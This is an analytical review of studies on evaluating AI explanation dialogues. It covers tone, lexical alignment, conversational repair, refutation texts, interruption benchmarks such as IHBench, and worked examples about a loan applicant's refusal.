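| Felt understanding afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
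| Enabledness questions answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |

Only the differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. The new instructions therefore made people more engaged, but there is no evidence that people understood more. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in comprehension runs from roughly −4 to +3 percentage points, which rules out a large benefit. For enabledness, it runs from about −3 to +8, so a useful benefit remains possible.

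This experiment measures the effect of telling the model to adapt, which differs from the effect of adaptation itself because the model followed the instruction unevenly. In the 14 conversations with the instructed model where listeners signalled that they did not understand, Fichtel and colleagues compared the model's explanations before and after that point using the Gunning Fog index, which rises with longer sentences and harder words. The index fell by about 15% for sleep and 14% for black holes, as it should if the model was simplifying, but rose by 38% for Quarto. Today's models follow long instructions much better than Llama 3.1 did, so a repeat of the experiment might find a benefit that this one could not.

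Fichtel and colleagues also noticed that comprehension scores varied more in the instructed group, and they suggest that checking and adapting helped some people. But the standard deviations are close (16.6 and 15.6 percentage points), and a wider spread around the same average would mean others did worse. Participants in both groups could earn a £1.50 bonus for showing an interest in the topic. This may have led the default group to try harder than people normally would, and so hidden some of the advantage of an explainer that encourages them.

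*Is That Clear?* (2026) tests a single component, an assistant's clarifying questions. People who judged plans from an assistant were more satisfied when it asked such questions (5.3 against 4.9 on a 7-point scale) and felt that it understood their requirements better (5.4 against 4.9). Their trust ratings did not differ significantly, yet when asked directly, 81% agreed that the questions had made them trust the final response more. People's own accounts of what influenced them are therefore a poor substitute for a comparison group. Participants also felt less need to double-check the responses when the assistant had asked questions, which would be a drawback whenever a response was wrong.

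### The explainer's words

People in conversation tend to settle on the same words for the same things, which *Measuring and implementing lexical alignment* (2025) describes as lexical alignment. If Dana talks about her "cards", an aligned assistant does too, while a misaligned one keeps saying "revolving credit".

Srivastava, Theune and Catala (2023), in *The Role of Lexical Alignment in Human Understanding of Explanations*, tested whether people understand an explanation better when the agent giving it adopts their words. Some participants talked to an agent that did this, others talked to one that did not, and a third group had no dialogue. The explanation drew on a fixed set of causes and effects. The first group recalled more than either of the others and also did better on yes-or-no questions that required inference.

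The comparison between the two agents is the more informative one, since both groups had a conversation. But the result could mean either that alignment helped or that misalignment hurt, because an agent that keeps replacing your words with its own may be confusing. We can't use the group without a dialogue to tell which, because it differed from the aligned group in so many other ways. Recall questions may also favour the aligned agent, because people more easily remember terms they chose themselves. This is less of a problem for the inference questions.

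Alignment might help without making the explanation any clearer. Spillner and Wenig (2021), in *Talk to Me on My Level*, found that users were less frustrated and felt the task took less work when a chatbot aligned its language with theirs. A listener who puts less effort into translating "revolving credit" into "cards" has more attention left for the reason she was refused.

### A friendly tone

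Studies of tone have mostly measured what people think of the explainer. *Who wants to be nagged by AI?* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) showed 70 people aged 60 to 83 illustrated stories about Robin, a fictional home voice assistant. Participants heard Robin give reminders or emergency alerts and then explain them. Half heard an agreeable Robin and half a less agreeable one.

The agreeable Robin got higher median ratings for trust (3.75 against 3.35 out of 5), likeability (4.25 against 3.40) and satisfaction with its explanations (4.07 against 3.75). Ratings of its intelligence did not differ significantly between the two versions, but people thought Robin more intelligent when its explanations cited live sensor data than when they cited earlier conversations. In emergencies, the agreeable version was still more likeable, but its advantages in trust and satisfaction were no longer significant.

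Participants in this study could not reply to Robin, so neither the choice of questions nor the effort of asking them can explain the results. The study is therefore a fairly clean test of tone, and it suggests that a letter with the right tone might earn similar ratings. However, a language model wrote the explanations separately for each tone, and small differences in content may remain even though Mathur and colleagues reviewed them for consistency and clarity. Without a neutral version, the study also can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of rudeness. Some participants complained of "unnecessary digs" from the less agreeable Robin, so rudeness may have lowered its ratings more than warmth raised the other's. The study did not test understanding, and it measured reliance with a questionnaire.

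*Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026) reports similar advantages in trust, reliance and satisfaction for an agreeable Robin, with the evidence behind the explanations held constant. However, the agreeable explanations contained hedges as well as polite phrases, and a hedge can change what an explanation asserts even when the evidence is the same. "Your balances may have lowered your score" is gentler than "Your balances lowered your score", but also a weaker claim.

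Better ratings need not lead to different decisions. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm an AI system was and how far it adapted to the participant's context. The share of participants who changed their decision from approval to rejection after the interaction was similar in every version, between 38% and 44%, although participants who trusted the system's competence more were more likely to follow it.

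### Engagement measured from transcripts

These researchers all assigned people to different versions of an explainer. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) instead looked for patterns in 397 conversations that 152 people in the United States and India had with a chatbot about political issues such as crime rates and air quality. Before and after each conversation, participants answered the same knowledge questions and rated their confidence in their understanding. The researchers calculated what share of the chatbot's responses consisted of explanation. They measured participants' engagement by counting words that suggest thinking, such as "realize" and "understand", and words for causes, doubt and certainty.

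Confidence rose more in conversations with a larger share of explanation. Knowledge did not, and the association was slightly negative, though not significant (p = 0.10). Furniturewala and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanation contributes to learning by making people more engaged. They base this on a mediation analysis, which divides the path from explanation to learning into two steps:

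indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the change in engagement that goes with more explanation, and *b* is the change in learning that goes with more engagement when the amount of explanation is held constant. The indirect effect was significant but negative (z = −2.25), so either *a* or *b* must be negative. If engaged people learned more, as the paper assumes, then listeners were *less* engaged in conversations with more explanation, which contradicts the paper's conclusion.

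The analysis would not support a causal claim even if the sign were positive, and Furniturewala and colleagues call their results associative. Nobody assigned the amount of explanation or the level of engagement. People who already follow politics may write more thoughtful messages and also learn more. Listeners may also influence the chatbot, which was instructed to nudge people with questions when their replies were short or vague. A listener's engagement could therefore help determine how much of the chatbot's output was explanation. Establishing the claim in the paper's subtitle, that engagement and efficacy "matter more than explanations", would require an experiment.

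The study does suggest who might benefit from a longer conversation. Longer conversations were associated with larger gains in knowledge among people who used many reflective words and among those who felt able to understand politics, but not reliably among the others. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to short or long conversations.

### Explainers who drift from their instructions

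Even in an experiment, a live explainer may not give the version of an explanation that the researcher intended. In *Bridging the Dual Nature*, Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) trained five student assistants to explain the board game Quarto in three ways. Players place pieces on a board of 16 squares and choose which piece their opponent must place next. The assistants were to focus on the pieces and rules with some listeners, on strategy and the point of the game with others, and on connecting the two with a third group. The assistants had no script, and the listeners thought they were ordinary participants.

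In the first third of the conversation, 96% of what assistants with the first instruction said about the game concerned the pieces and rules. By the last third, that had fallen to 82%. The general instruction to explain the game so that the other person could win may have drawn them towards strategy. Assistants told to concentrate on strategy still devoted 26% of their talk to the pieces and rules, probably because strategy makes little sense without them.

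The conversations also differed in length, averaging 266 seconds when the assistants concentrated on rules, 514 when they concentrated on strategy and 455 when they connected the two. The researchers analysed the tests of 104 listeners and found no significant difference in understanding between the rules and strategy groups. If the strategy group had understood more, the extra time might have been the reason.

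Listeners who heard the connected explanations scored higher on enabledness than the other two groups combined (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence that content matters, because comparing all three groups separately gives no significant difference (p = 0.087). Terfloth and colleagues also excluded two people who failed an attention check, and they report that the first result is no longer significant when those two are included (p = 0.11).

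Because they coded the transcripts, they could see how far the explainers had kept to the plan. The lender would need to do the same for group F, checking that the plain assistant gave applicants the same facts as the friendly one. It could prevent drift by restricting both assistants to approved answers, but they would then have no good reply to unforeseen questions, and answering those is one of the main reasons for having a conversation.

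### Scoring the explanation and the talk together

Mathur and Desai claim that timing and tone help determine whether an explanation works. They argue that an explanation carries a different weight after a frustrating exchange than it does in isolation. If they are right, an evaluator should not separate an explanation from the talk around it, because removing the talk around Dana's explanation gives group D a different explanation to read.

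There is also a statistical argument for this position, which they do not make. Suppose the lender tests a letter and a conversation, each in a plain and a friendly tone, and gets these scores:

| | Plain tone | Friendly tone |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 50 | 50 |
| Conversation | 55 | 70 |

The friendly conversation beats the plain letter by 20 points. If we add the conversation first, it contributes 5 points and friendliness contributes 15. If we add friendliness first, friendliness contributes nothing and the conversation contributes all 20. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the gain is due to tone. Friendliness could add more to a conversation than to a letter if people ask an unfriendly assistant very few questions. The steps from A to E in the loan design have the same limitation, because their sizes could change if the lender removed the components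 in a different order.

But the lender has to vary tone and conversation separately to discover that they work together. If it had tested only the friendly conversation and the plain letter, it might have spent money on a friendlier letter, which in this example achieves nothing. Mathur and Desai also ask whether people would understand, trust or challenge the same facts differently if a warm agent delivered them instead of an authoritative one. Answering that requires holding the facts constant and varying the delivery, as the two tried to do with Rahman in the Robin study.

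A single score for the whole conversation is enough if the lender only has to choose between the assistant and the letter, or between two assistants, since applicants will get the explanation and the talk around it together. It also suits failures like Kimi's, which build up over several turns. It can't show whether a better letter would do just as well, or whether the benefit would remain if the assistant's tone changed. It also can't show whether applicants accept a refusal because they understand it or because they like the assistant. This last distinction matters most when the refusal is a mistake, because an applicant who has been reassured may never appeal.

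## Measuring whether a repaired explanation improves understanding

Dana's assistant corrected her misreading at turn 4, and by turn 7 she had the reason right. The correction probably helped, but between those turns she had also learned a new term and had more time to think. To show that a repair worked, an evaluator has to know what the listener understood before and after it, and what she would have understood without it.

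### Who notices the problem and who fixes it

The idea of repair comes from conversation analysis, the detailed study of how one turn leads to the next in recordings of ordinary talk. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) preferred "repair" to "correction" because people often go back over something that was not a mistake, as when they search for a name or replace a word that was already fine. The trouble source is whatever the repair deals with. Turn 2 of Dana's conversation was a trouble source even though everything in it was true. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), which examines how language models handle repair, uses the word in the same wide sense.

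Schegloff and his co-authors asked separately who starts a repair and who completes it. Either can be the person who produced the trouble source or the other party, which gives four combinations. If the trouble source is something the assistant told Dana, they might look like this:

| | The assistant completes the repair | Dana completes the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant starts it | It mentions 90% of her credit and adds at once that it means her cards, not the new loan | It can't tell which of two cards a balance belongs to, and she supplies the name |
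| Dana starts it | She asks "90% of what?" and it tells her | She tells it that the figure should be 80%, because she paid some off last week |

In the conversations studied, people repaired their own talk far more often than other people's. For explanations, the lower left cell matters most because the listener notices the problem, but the explainer usually has the knowledge to fix it.

A listener's request for repair can be more or less specific. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined informal conversations between families and friends in 12 languages. The 48.5 hours of recordings contained 2,053 repairs started by the listener, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Nearly all took one of three forms. An open request, such as "Huh?", shows only that something went wrong. A restricted request, such as "Who?", identifies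 the part that caused the trouble. A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. In every language, people tended to choose the most specific form they could.

Dana could have responded to turn 2 with "Sorry?", "90% of what?" or "You mean my cards are nearly full?" The last gives an evaluator the most information, because it shows what she thinks the answer means. It would also let the assistant reply with yes or no. "Sorry?" might only mean that she hadn't heard the words, and Dingemanse and colleagues found that open requests like this were much more common when there was background noise. Evaluators should count problems of hearing separately from problems of understanding.

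### Misreadings that nobody notices

The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes covers only problems that listeners noticed. Dana didn't notice hers, and the assistant could correct it only because she happened to state her conclusion.

Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls this third position repair. The trouble source is in first position, a reply that reveals the misunderstanding is in second, and the original speaker's correction is in third. Turn 4, which begins "No, the amount was fine", fits this pattern well.

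If the speaker misses the misunderstanding, the listener may still discover it from what the speaker says next. In one of Schegloff's examples, a visiting researcher asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. He then asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall. "Oh, you want one," she says, realizing he had not been asking to borrow hers. Similarly, if the assistant had ignored turn 3 and offered to show how close each card was to its limit, Dana might have realized that the size of the loan was not the problem.

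After this point, speakers have no regular opportunity to catch a misunderstanding. Schegloff illustrates this with a radio phone-in from the late 1960s. The host and a caller had been discussing both Korea and Vietnam, and both kept saying "there". The caller, meaning Korea, maintained that American troops were there for the United Nations. The host thought he meant Vietnam and asked where he had got "that cockeyed idea". By the end they were almost shouting, and each thought the other was ill-informed or ill-tempered. They discovered the mistake only because the caller rang back later to read out a passage from an almanac.

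An unnoticed misreading is the hardest case for an evaluator too. If Dana had replied "I see" at turn 3, the transcript would contain no request or correction, just like the transcript of a conversation that had gone perfectly. A speaker may also notice a misunderstanding and let it pass, as Schegloff points out. So the absence of repairs doesn't show that a listener understood, and a conversation with several repairs may have gone better than one with none.

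An assistant that waits for questions will mainly help people who know they are confused. To help those who don't realize it, the assistant has to find out what they think, for example by asking a test question.

### Detection, attempt and result

A repair can fail because nobody notices the problem, because the explainer responds badly, or because a good response doesn't help this listener. An overall score can't distinguish these failures, so each stage needs its own measure.

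Detection is the share of misreadings that one of the parties notices. To measure this, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a short test after the explanation whose answers the assistant never sees. The evaluator can then check the transcript for a response to each error the test revealed. False alarms also matter, because an assistant that treated every listener as confused would detect every misreading but would waste the time of people who had understood, and might unsettle some of them.

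An evaluation that ignores whether an assistant notices misreadings can make it look much better than it is. Suppose the assistant notices half of all misreadings and corrects 80% of those. It has corrected 40% of all misreadings, but a researcher who examined only the attempted repairs would report 80%.

The attempt is what the explainer does about the problem. It might repeat the explanation, simplify it, define a term, name the misreading or offer a different explanation. A useful measure is the share of attempts that address the listener's error. Turn 4 addresses Dana's error by telling her that the amount was fine. Repeating turn 2 in shorter sentences would also have been an attempt, but it would have addressed a difficulty she didn't have.

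Annotators should judge a repair attempt without knowing how it turned out, or they may label whatever worked as well aimed. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, tries to separate an attempt's quality from its outcome in 18 published accounts by people who used AI to write software. In these accounts the user, not the system, makes the repair attempt, and the thing being repaired is the system's output. Sato defines a good attempt as one that states a condition the next output can be checked against, whether or not the attempt succeeds. But the accounts describe the attempt and what happened next in the same passage, so the analysts could not judge the attempts blind, as Sato acknowledges. Researchers studying explanation dialogues can easily avoid this by showing annotators the transcript only up to the end of the attempt.

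The result of a repair is the change in what the listener understands, and a good attempt doesn't guarantee one. In two of Sato's cases, the user received relevant help but couldn't use it. One user received two suggestions from the same reviewer, carried out the one that could be restated as an instruction, and abandoned the one that required their own judgement. These are self-reports, and two cases can't establish how common the problem is.

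Attempts at repair also fail in ordinary conversation. Schegloff and colleagues quote a speaker who can't remember the name of a man who had worked at a garage. The speaker tries to identify the man by his job, the person his wife ran off with and his 1932 Oldsmobile, but the listener still doesn't know who he means. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that people on the site often start repairs but leave many unfinished. Counting attempts would therefore be a poor way to measure success in either setting.

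### Repair rate, harm rate and net effect

The result needs two rates, because a second explanation can also confuse someone who had understood the first:

- Repair rate = listeners who were wrong before and right after / all who were wrong before
- Harm rate = listeners who were right before and wrong after / all who were right before

Suppose a lender gives 200 people the explanation in turn 2 and asks each of them a question about it. It then gives half of them a repaired explanation and asks the other half to reread the original. Finally, everyone answers a new question that tests for the same misreading. It should not be the same question, because people might simply remember that their first answer was wrong. In each group, 40 of the 100 people are right at first, and the invented results are:

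| | Repaired explanation | Rereading |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong, then right (repair rate) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Right, then wrong (harm rate) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Right at the end | 40 + 30 − 4 = 66 | 40 + 12 − 2 = 50 |

The net effect is the difference between the final scores, 66 − 50 = 16 points. Without the rereading group, the lender would have credited the repair with the full 26-point rise from 40 to 66.

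Some of the apparent repairs in both groups are luck. If the question has five options, 60 people who were wrong and now guess at random will give about 12 right answers, as many as the rereading group did. Some of the 60 were also selected for accidental errors. They had understood the explanation but misread the question or clicked the wrong button, and most of them will do better next time whatever the lender shows them. Similarly, some people who were right by luck will get the second question wrong, which looks like harm from the explanation. Both groups contain about the same number of lucky and unlucky people, so subtracting one result from the other removes these effects on average. It also removes the benefit of a second look at the explanation and of any hint in the first question.

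The net effect depends on how many people were wrong to begin with:

net effect = share wrong × difference in repair rates − share right × difference in harm rates

In the example, this is 0.60 × 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.16. If the original explanation had been clearer and 90% of people had understood it, the same rates would give 0.10 × 0.30 − 0.90 × 0.05 = −0.015, so giving everyone the repaired explanation would do slightly more harm than good. The benefit and harm cancel out when about 86% of people are right at first. This is a strong reason to work on detecting wrong readings, because an assistant that repaired only those would keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

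Even 100 people per group give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from about 2 to 30 points. The harm rates are based on only four people in the repaired-explanation group and two in the rereading group, so the lender could not tell whether the repaired explanation really did more harm.

#### When to randomise

The lender should assign people to the two groups after it has found out who is wrong, because otherwise the two repair rates can describe different kinds of people. Suppose it assigns 100 people to a plain assistant and 100 to a friendly one at the start. With the plain assistant, 60 people misread the explanation and 30 of them recover, a repair rate of 50%. The friendly assistant prevents the 30 misreadings that are easiest to correct, so only the 30 hardest remain, and it repairs 6 of them, or 20%. The friendly assistant looks much worse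 at repair, but 76 of its listeners end up right, compared with 70 for the plain one.

If the lender randomises after the first question, the listeners who answered it wrongly will be similar in each group, apart from chance differences. It should separately randomise those who answered correctly, since otherwise it can't measure whether the repair harms their understanding. In a live conversation, the software could randomise whenever a listener reveals a misreading. When Dana said "So I asked for too much", it could have chosen at random between showing her turn 2 again and naming her mistake. This trial would cover only the misreadings the software detects, and the lender would have to correct the people in the rereading group after the final test.

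### Telling people what an explanation cannot show

The most detailed evidence on repairing AI explanations comes from interviews and an experiment that Xuan and colleagues published in September 2026. They studied misreadings that arise when someone uses a chart to answer a question outside its explanation scope, such as ranking features by the steepness of their ICE curves. They call such explanations leaky because people can't tell where the scope ends without knowing details of how the explanation was made, which the explanation doesn't show.

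#### Nine interviews

The nine participants examined the three kinds of explanation one at a time, then saw them all on a dashboard. Together, the three explanations could answer every question, but people often kept relying on the one they liked best. One participant had ranked the features from the ICE curves and, when the feature importance chart seemed to agree, took this as proof that ICE curves can be used for ranking, so the additional explanation strengthened the misreading. Another found the feature importance chart confusing and went back to using ICE curves for everything.

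The participants then chose one explanation to explore with a chat assistant, which answered each question with a suitable explanation but didn't tell them why the first one couldn't answer it. One participant read about local feature importance but still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Another asked why ICE curves couldn't rank features and said they would rather use the curves anyway. Both participants had received the right information, but nothing in it contradicted the assumption behind their mistake.

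The interviews show how a misreading can persist despite a correct answer. Xuan and colleagues describe examples but don't count how many misreadings persisted, so the interviews provide no repair rate. The procedure may also have made the misreadings harder to correct than usual, since participants had to explain aloud how they reached each answer. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that corrections of misinformation worked less well when people had come up with reasons to support it. Corrections may also work less well for a listener who has just defended a reading of a chart.

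#### The experiment

Xuan and colleagues then built Explanation Navigator, a chat assistant that uses the language model GPT-5.1. It identifies what the user wants to know and checks whether the chart on the screen shows it. If not, the assistant says why and then provides an explanation that does. For example, if a user looking at an ICE curve asked which feature mattered most, the assistant would explain why the curve can't show that, then add a feature importance chart while keeping the ICE curve on the screen.

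In an online experiment, 316 people saw either local feature importance charts or ICE curves for two applicants. For each kind of chart, one group had only the chart and a short note about it, a second could also question a version of the assistant that stated the chart's limits but gave no further explanation, and a third used the full assistant. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants, without help from the assistant. People could answer four from the chart, and for the other six the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

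| Correct answers | Chart only | Limits stated | Limits stated and suitable explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local feature importance, questions the chart could not answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, questions the chart could not answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Local feature importance, questions the chart could answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

In the first two rows, the change from each column to the next is statistically significant. The gains are large, but people using the full assistant still drew an unsupported conclusion on more than a third of the questions that the chart could not answer.

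People learned to recognize which questions could be answered from the chart, rather than merely answering "cannot tell" more often. If they had raised their score on the unanswerable questions from 28.7% to 65.7% by using that answer indiscriminately, they would have had to switch to it in about 52% of cases where they would otherwise have chosen something else. Their score on the answerable questions would then have fallen from 67.6% to about 32%. Instead, it rose to 80.4%. With the full assistant, the score on answerable questions about ICE curves also rose, by 13.4 points.

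The version that only stated the limits may have made some people too cautious. Judging by the published overall scores for ICE curves, this group got about 72% of the answerable questions right, against 76% for the group with only the chart. But the overall scores may be unreliable, because those for local feature importance don't match the separate scores in the table. The paper gives overall scores of 49.3% for the chart alone and 76.0% for the full assistant, while the separate scores work out to 44.3% and 71.6%. The full assistant is well ahead on both sets of figures.

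People may also have learned something quite narrow. The test repeated the same five types of question for each new applicant, and the chat window suggested some very similar questions. A person could have memorized which of these types a feature importance chart can answer without being able to judge an unfamiliar question or a different chart.

#### How much of the gain is repair

Nobody took a test before the conversation, so the experiment can't measure a repair rate or a harm rate. Some people may never have misread the chart because the assistant explained its limits first. For a designer, preventing a misreading is as good as repairing one, and probably easier. If people in the full-assistant groups would otherwise have scored the same as those with only the chart, the assistant corrected or prevented at least 52% of their wrong answers for local feature importance and at least 53%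 for ICE curves. The experiment can't separate prevention from repair in these figures.

The chat groups' results also reflect whatever else the conversation changed. People with only the chart took 10.1 minutes on average to complete the study, while the two chat groups took 15.7 and 16.2 minutes. The chat groups also had to ask at least five questions about each applicant and were told to find out what the chart "can or cannot provide". That instruction could have improved their answers by itself. A fairer baseline group would have received the same instruction and the same amount of time to reread the chart and the note, much like the rereading group in the lender's trial.

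The comparison between the two chat groups is much less confounded, because they had the same instructions, spent similar amounts of time with the assistant (6.4 and 7.4 minutes), and asked a similar number of questions (11.4 and 12.1). Adding the suitable explanation raised recognition of unsupported conclusions by 16.0 points for local feature importance and 26.3 points for ICE curves. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing a chart that can answer the question makes the limits of the first chart clearer by contrast.

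No group received the suitable explanation without also being told the first chart's limits. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because that kind of assistant had not reliably corrected people in the interviews. But nine interviews are weak evidence for that decision, especially because those participants had already committed to their misreadings. The missing group might have scored 35%, which would show that the statement of limits is essential, or 65%, which would show that it adds nothing once people have the right chart. This is the most important gap in the experiment because the paper's main idea is that people need to hear why their inference fails.

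Detection also remains largely untested. Xuan and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the assistant had picked an appropriate tool for 83 of them. This measures the quality of its attempts, but they did not measure how many misreadings it missed. The assistant looks for a mismatch between a person's question and the chart, so it can't help someone who silently assumes that the steepest curve is the most important. Everyone in the experiment had to ask questions, and 77.5% of these went beyond what the chart could show, but many people outside an experiment would look at the chart briefly without asking anything.

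Ratings alone would have been misleading about the assistant that only stated limits. People who used it with feature importance charts understood the chart better than people who saw only the chart, but rated it as less detailed. Hearing what a chart can't show presumably made its gaps more obvious. Ratings didn't drop in this way when the assistant also gave the suitable explanation.

### What refutation texts add

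Explanation Navigator follows a method that education researchers have tested for decades. A refutation text states a common misconception, says it is wrong and then gives the correct account, while an ordinary text gives only the correct account. For Dana's letter, the refutation might be: "Some applicants think they asked for too much. That was not the reason. Your cards are close to their limits."

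One theory of why this works is that people can't erase an old belief, so the new one has to compete with it. Reading the two side by side helps them notice the conflict. An answer about feature importance did not change what Xuan's interviewees believed about ICE curves, perhaps because they could store the answer as a separate fact.

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Compared with other texts, refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations and reduced inaccurate ones by 0.38. An effect of 0.37 means a randomly chosen reader of a refutation text would score higher than a randomly chosen reader of another text about 60% of the time. An earlier meta-analysis of 33 studies, *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera,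 2022), also found a moderate benefit.

This is good evidence that naming the error helps, and it partly makes up for the group missing from Xuan's experiment. In most of these studies, both groups received the correct information and only one also read a refutation. But the misconceptions concerned subjects such as climate change and Newtonian physics, not charts about a model. People often hold such beliefs for years, while someone who misreads an AI explanation may have held the mistaken belief for only a minute, which could make it easier to repair.

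The effect also varies widely between studies. For accurate beliefs, Danielson and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall between −0.53 and 1.26. They tested 26 possible reasons for the variation, including the topic, the style of the text and the age of the readers, and none explained it. A lender therefore could not rely on the average and would have to test its own wording.

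Researchers once worried that refutations might backfire, for example by introducing a misconception to people who had never heard of it. In the lender's trial, this would appear as a higher harm rate. Danielson and colleagues cite evidence that such effects are rare and small. Their own averages can't show whether this is true, because they combine readers whom the text corrected with any whom it confused. The effects were almost the same in studies that excluded people who already held accurate beliefs (0.36) and studies that didn't (0.38), although one might expect a larger benefit with the exclusion. Perhaps most people in the other studies held the misconception too.

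The first test can also contribute to a repair, since it may bring the misconception to mind just before the text refutes it. Danielson and colleagues describe a study by Jin and others that used the Solomon four-group design to check this. People who took the first test had an advantage, but refutation texts still worked better than ordinary ones.

#### Delay and the type of question

A repaired explanation may improve understanding only briefly. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* found that reading a refutation weakened participants' belief in misconceptions about teaching, but the effect soon disappeared. The refutation also didn't change whether they intended to use teaching practices based on those misconceptions. *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* found that a refutation helped people read a later text on the same misconception,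 but only if they read it soon afterwards. Xuan and colleagues tested people immediately, so we don't know whether their participants would still have recognized an unsupported conclusion a week later.

Whether a repair appears to work also depends on the type of question used to test understanding. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, readers of refutation texts did no better than other readers on true-or-false questions but gave significantly better explanations in their own words.

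#### Explaining again after a wrong answer

Refutation texts correct errors that the writer expects. In a conversation, the explainer can respond to the error a particular listener has made, which should be an advantage when misreadings are varied or unusual. The physics experiments by VanLehn and colleagues came close to testing this. When the material suited the students' level, discussing their errors with the tutor was not reliably better than reading a text with the same content. This suggests the content of a repair may matter more than its form.

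No published experiment on AI explanations seems to have first identified listeners' misreadings and then randomly assigned those listeners to a repair or a rereading. The lender could run one fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people who misread turn 2 as Dana did to three groups. The first would reread the turn, the second would read a standard refutation of the most common misreading, and the third would explain their conclusion to the assistant and get a reply. If the last two groups did equally well on a later test, the lender could put the refutation in its letter and use the assistant only for people whose misreadings the lender had not foreseen.

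## Interruptions and repeated requests

The repairs discussed so far mostly followed a complete explanation. In speech, a listener can also interrupt before the explainer has finished, and the evaluator then has to work out which explanation the listener received.

Suppose Dana phones the lender instead of typing. The assistant prepares this answer: "Two things lowered your score. One is that you're using 90% of your available credit. The other is that you opened three accounts in the past year. Paying down your cards would help soonest." The 90% includes Dana's store card. Just after the assistant says "you opened three", Dana cuts in: "Wait, does the 90% include my store card?"

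### Four checks on an interrupted explanation

The evaluator first has to record what the assistant had delivered before Dana interrupted. She has heard one reason and a fragment of the other, but not the advice about her cards. The assistant's text log may still contain all four sentences, and an evaluator who relied on it would credit the assistant with advice Dana never heard. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) describes Voice-Light, a system that avoids this error by treating the audio it played as the record of the conversation. Even that record may include too much, because someone about to interrupt may not take in the last few words.

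Dana interrupted during the second reason, but her question is about the first. An assistant that assumed she was asking about the current sentence might tell her whether the store card was one of the three new accounts.

The third check is whether the assistant answered her. "Store cards are a kind of revolving credit" is true and on topic, but it doesn't tell her whether the 90% includes hers.

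Finally, the evaluator checks whether the explanation resumed at the right place, without repeating or skipping anything. Here the assistant should go back to the start of the second reason, since "you opened three" is no use alone, and then give the advice. Four possible replies show how these last two checks can come apart:

| Assistant's reply | Answers Dana? | Resumes correctly? |
|---|---|---|
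| "Yes, it does. The other reason is that you opened three accounts in the past year. Paying down your cards would help soonest." | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes, it does. So, two things lowered your score. One is that you're using 90% of your available credit…" | Yes | No, it repeats what she heard |
| "Yes, it does. Is there anything else I can help with?" | Yes | No, it skips a reason and the advice |
| "…accounts in the past year. Paying down your cards would help soonest." | No | Yes, at the exact word |

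The last reply would have been the best one if Dana had only said "mm-hm".

### What IHBench scores

Most tests of interruptions measure whether a voice system stops talking and how fast. In *IHBench*, Tang, Salimi and colleagues (2026) test what the system says next. They used language models to write 45 phone conversations in which an assistant works through a fixed procedure, such as booking a home inspection, and the user interrupts. Each of the 428 interruptions is a separate test, in which the model being tested receives the conversation up to the cut-off and produces one reply.

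A second language model judges the reply in two ways. For task fulfilment, it compares the reply with one from GPT-4o Audio, a 2024 model, and picks the one that better accomplishes the next step. For recovery quality, it checks the reply against two to four criteria written for that interruption, and the reply passes only if it meets all of them. Under this strict rule, a model with an independent 85% chance of meeting each of three criteria would pass only 61% of the time.

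The next table gives an example of each type of interruption from Dana's call, with the recovery pass rates of two of the 27 model configurations. GPT Realtime 2 scored highest for task fulfilment, and the judge preferred its reply in 73% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning mode on, scored highest for recovery.

| Type and example | A good reply | Number | GPT Realtime 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
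|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler: "Mm-hm" | Continues from the exact word | 60 | 19% | 68% |
| Normal: "Does that include my store card?" | Answers, then returns to the procedure | 81 | 76% | 75% |
| Impatient: "Just tell me what to do" | Skips the rest and moves on | 84 | 52% | 58% |
| Correction: "Actually, my income is higher than I told you" | Accepts and uses the new information | 25 | 73% | 63% |
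| Topic switch: "Can you check my overdraft?" | Deals with it, then returns | 73 | 76% | 78% |
| Pushback: "That can't be right" | Responds calmly to the objection | 105 | 72% | 75% |
| All | | 428 | 62% | 70% |

Gemini's lead comes almost entirely from fillers such as "mm-hm". Without them, the published rates work out to about 75% for GPT-4o Audio, 71% for Gemini and 69% for GPT Realtime 2. The ranking therefore depends on how often the test users use fillers. Each model's overall score has a margin of error of around 4 points, so these rates are not evidence that GPT-4o Audio, the oldest model, recovers best.

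Tang and colleagues also asked people to judge a sample of replies from five models. The automatic judge and a person agreed on recovery 71% of the time (κ = 0.41), about as often as two people did (73%, κ = 0.40). A single verdict from either a person or the judge is therefore unreliable. The averages were more reliable, since people and the judge ranked the five models in the same order on recovery and differed only in the order of two adjacent models on task fulfilment.

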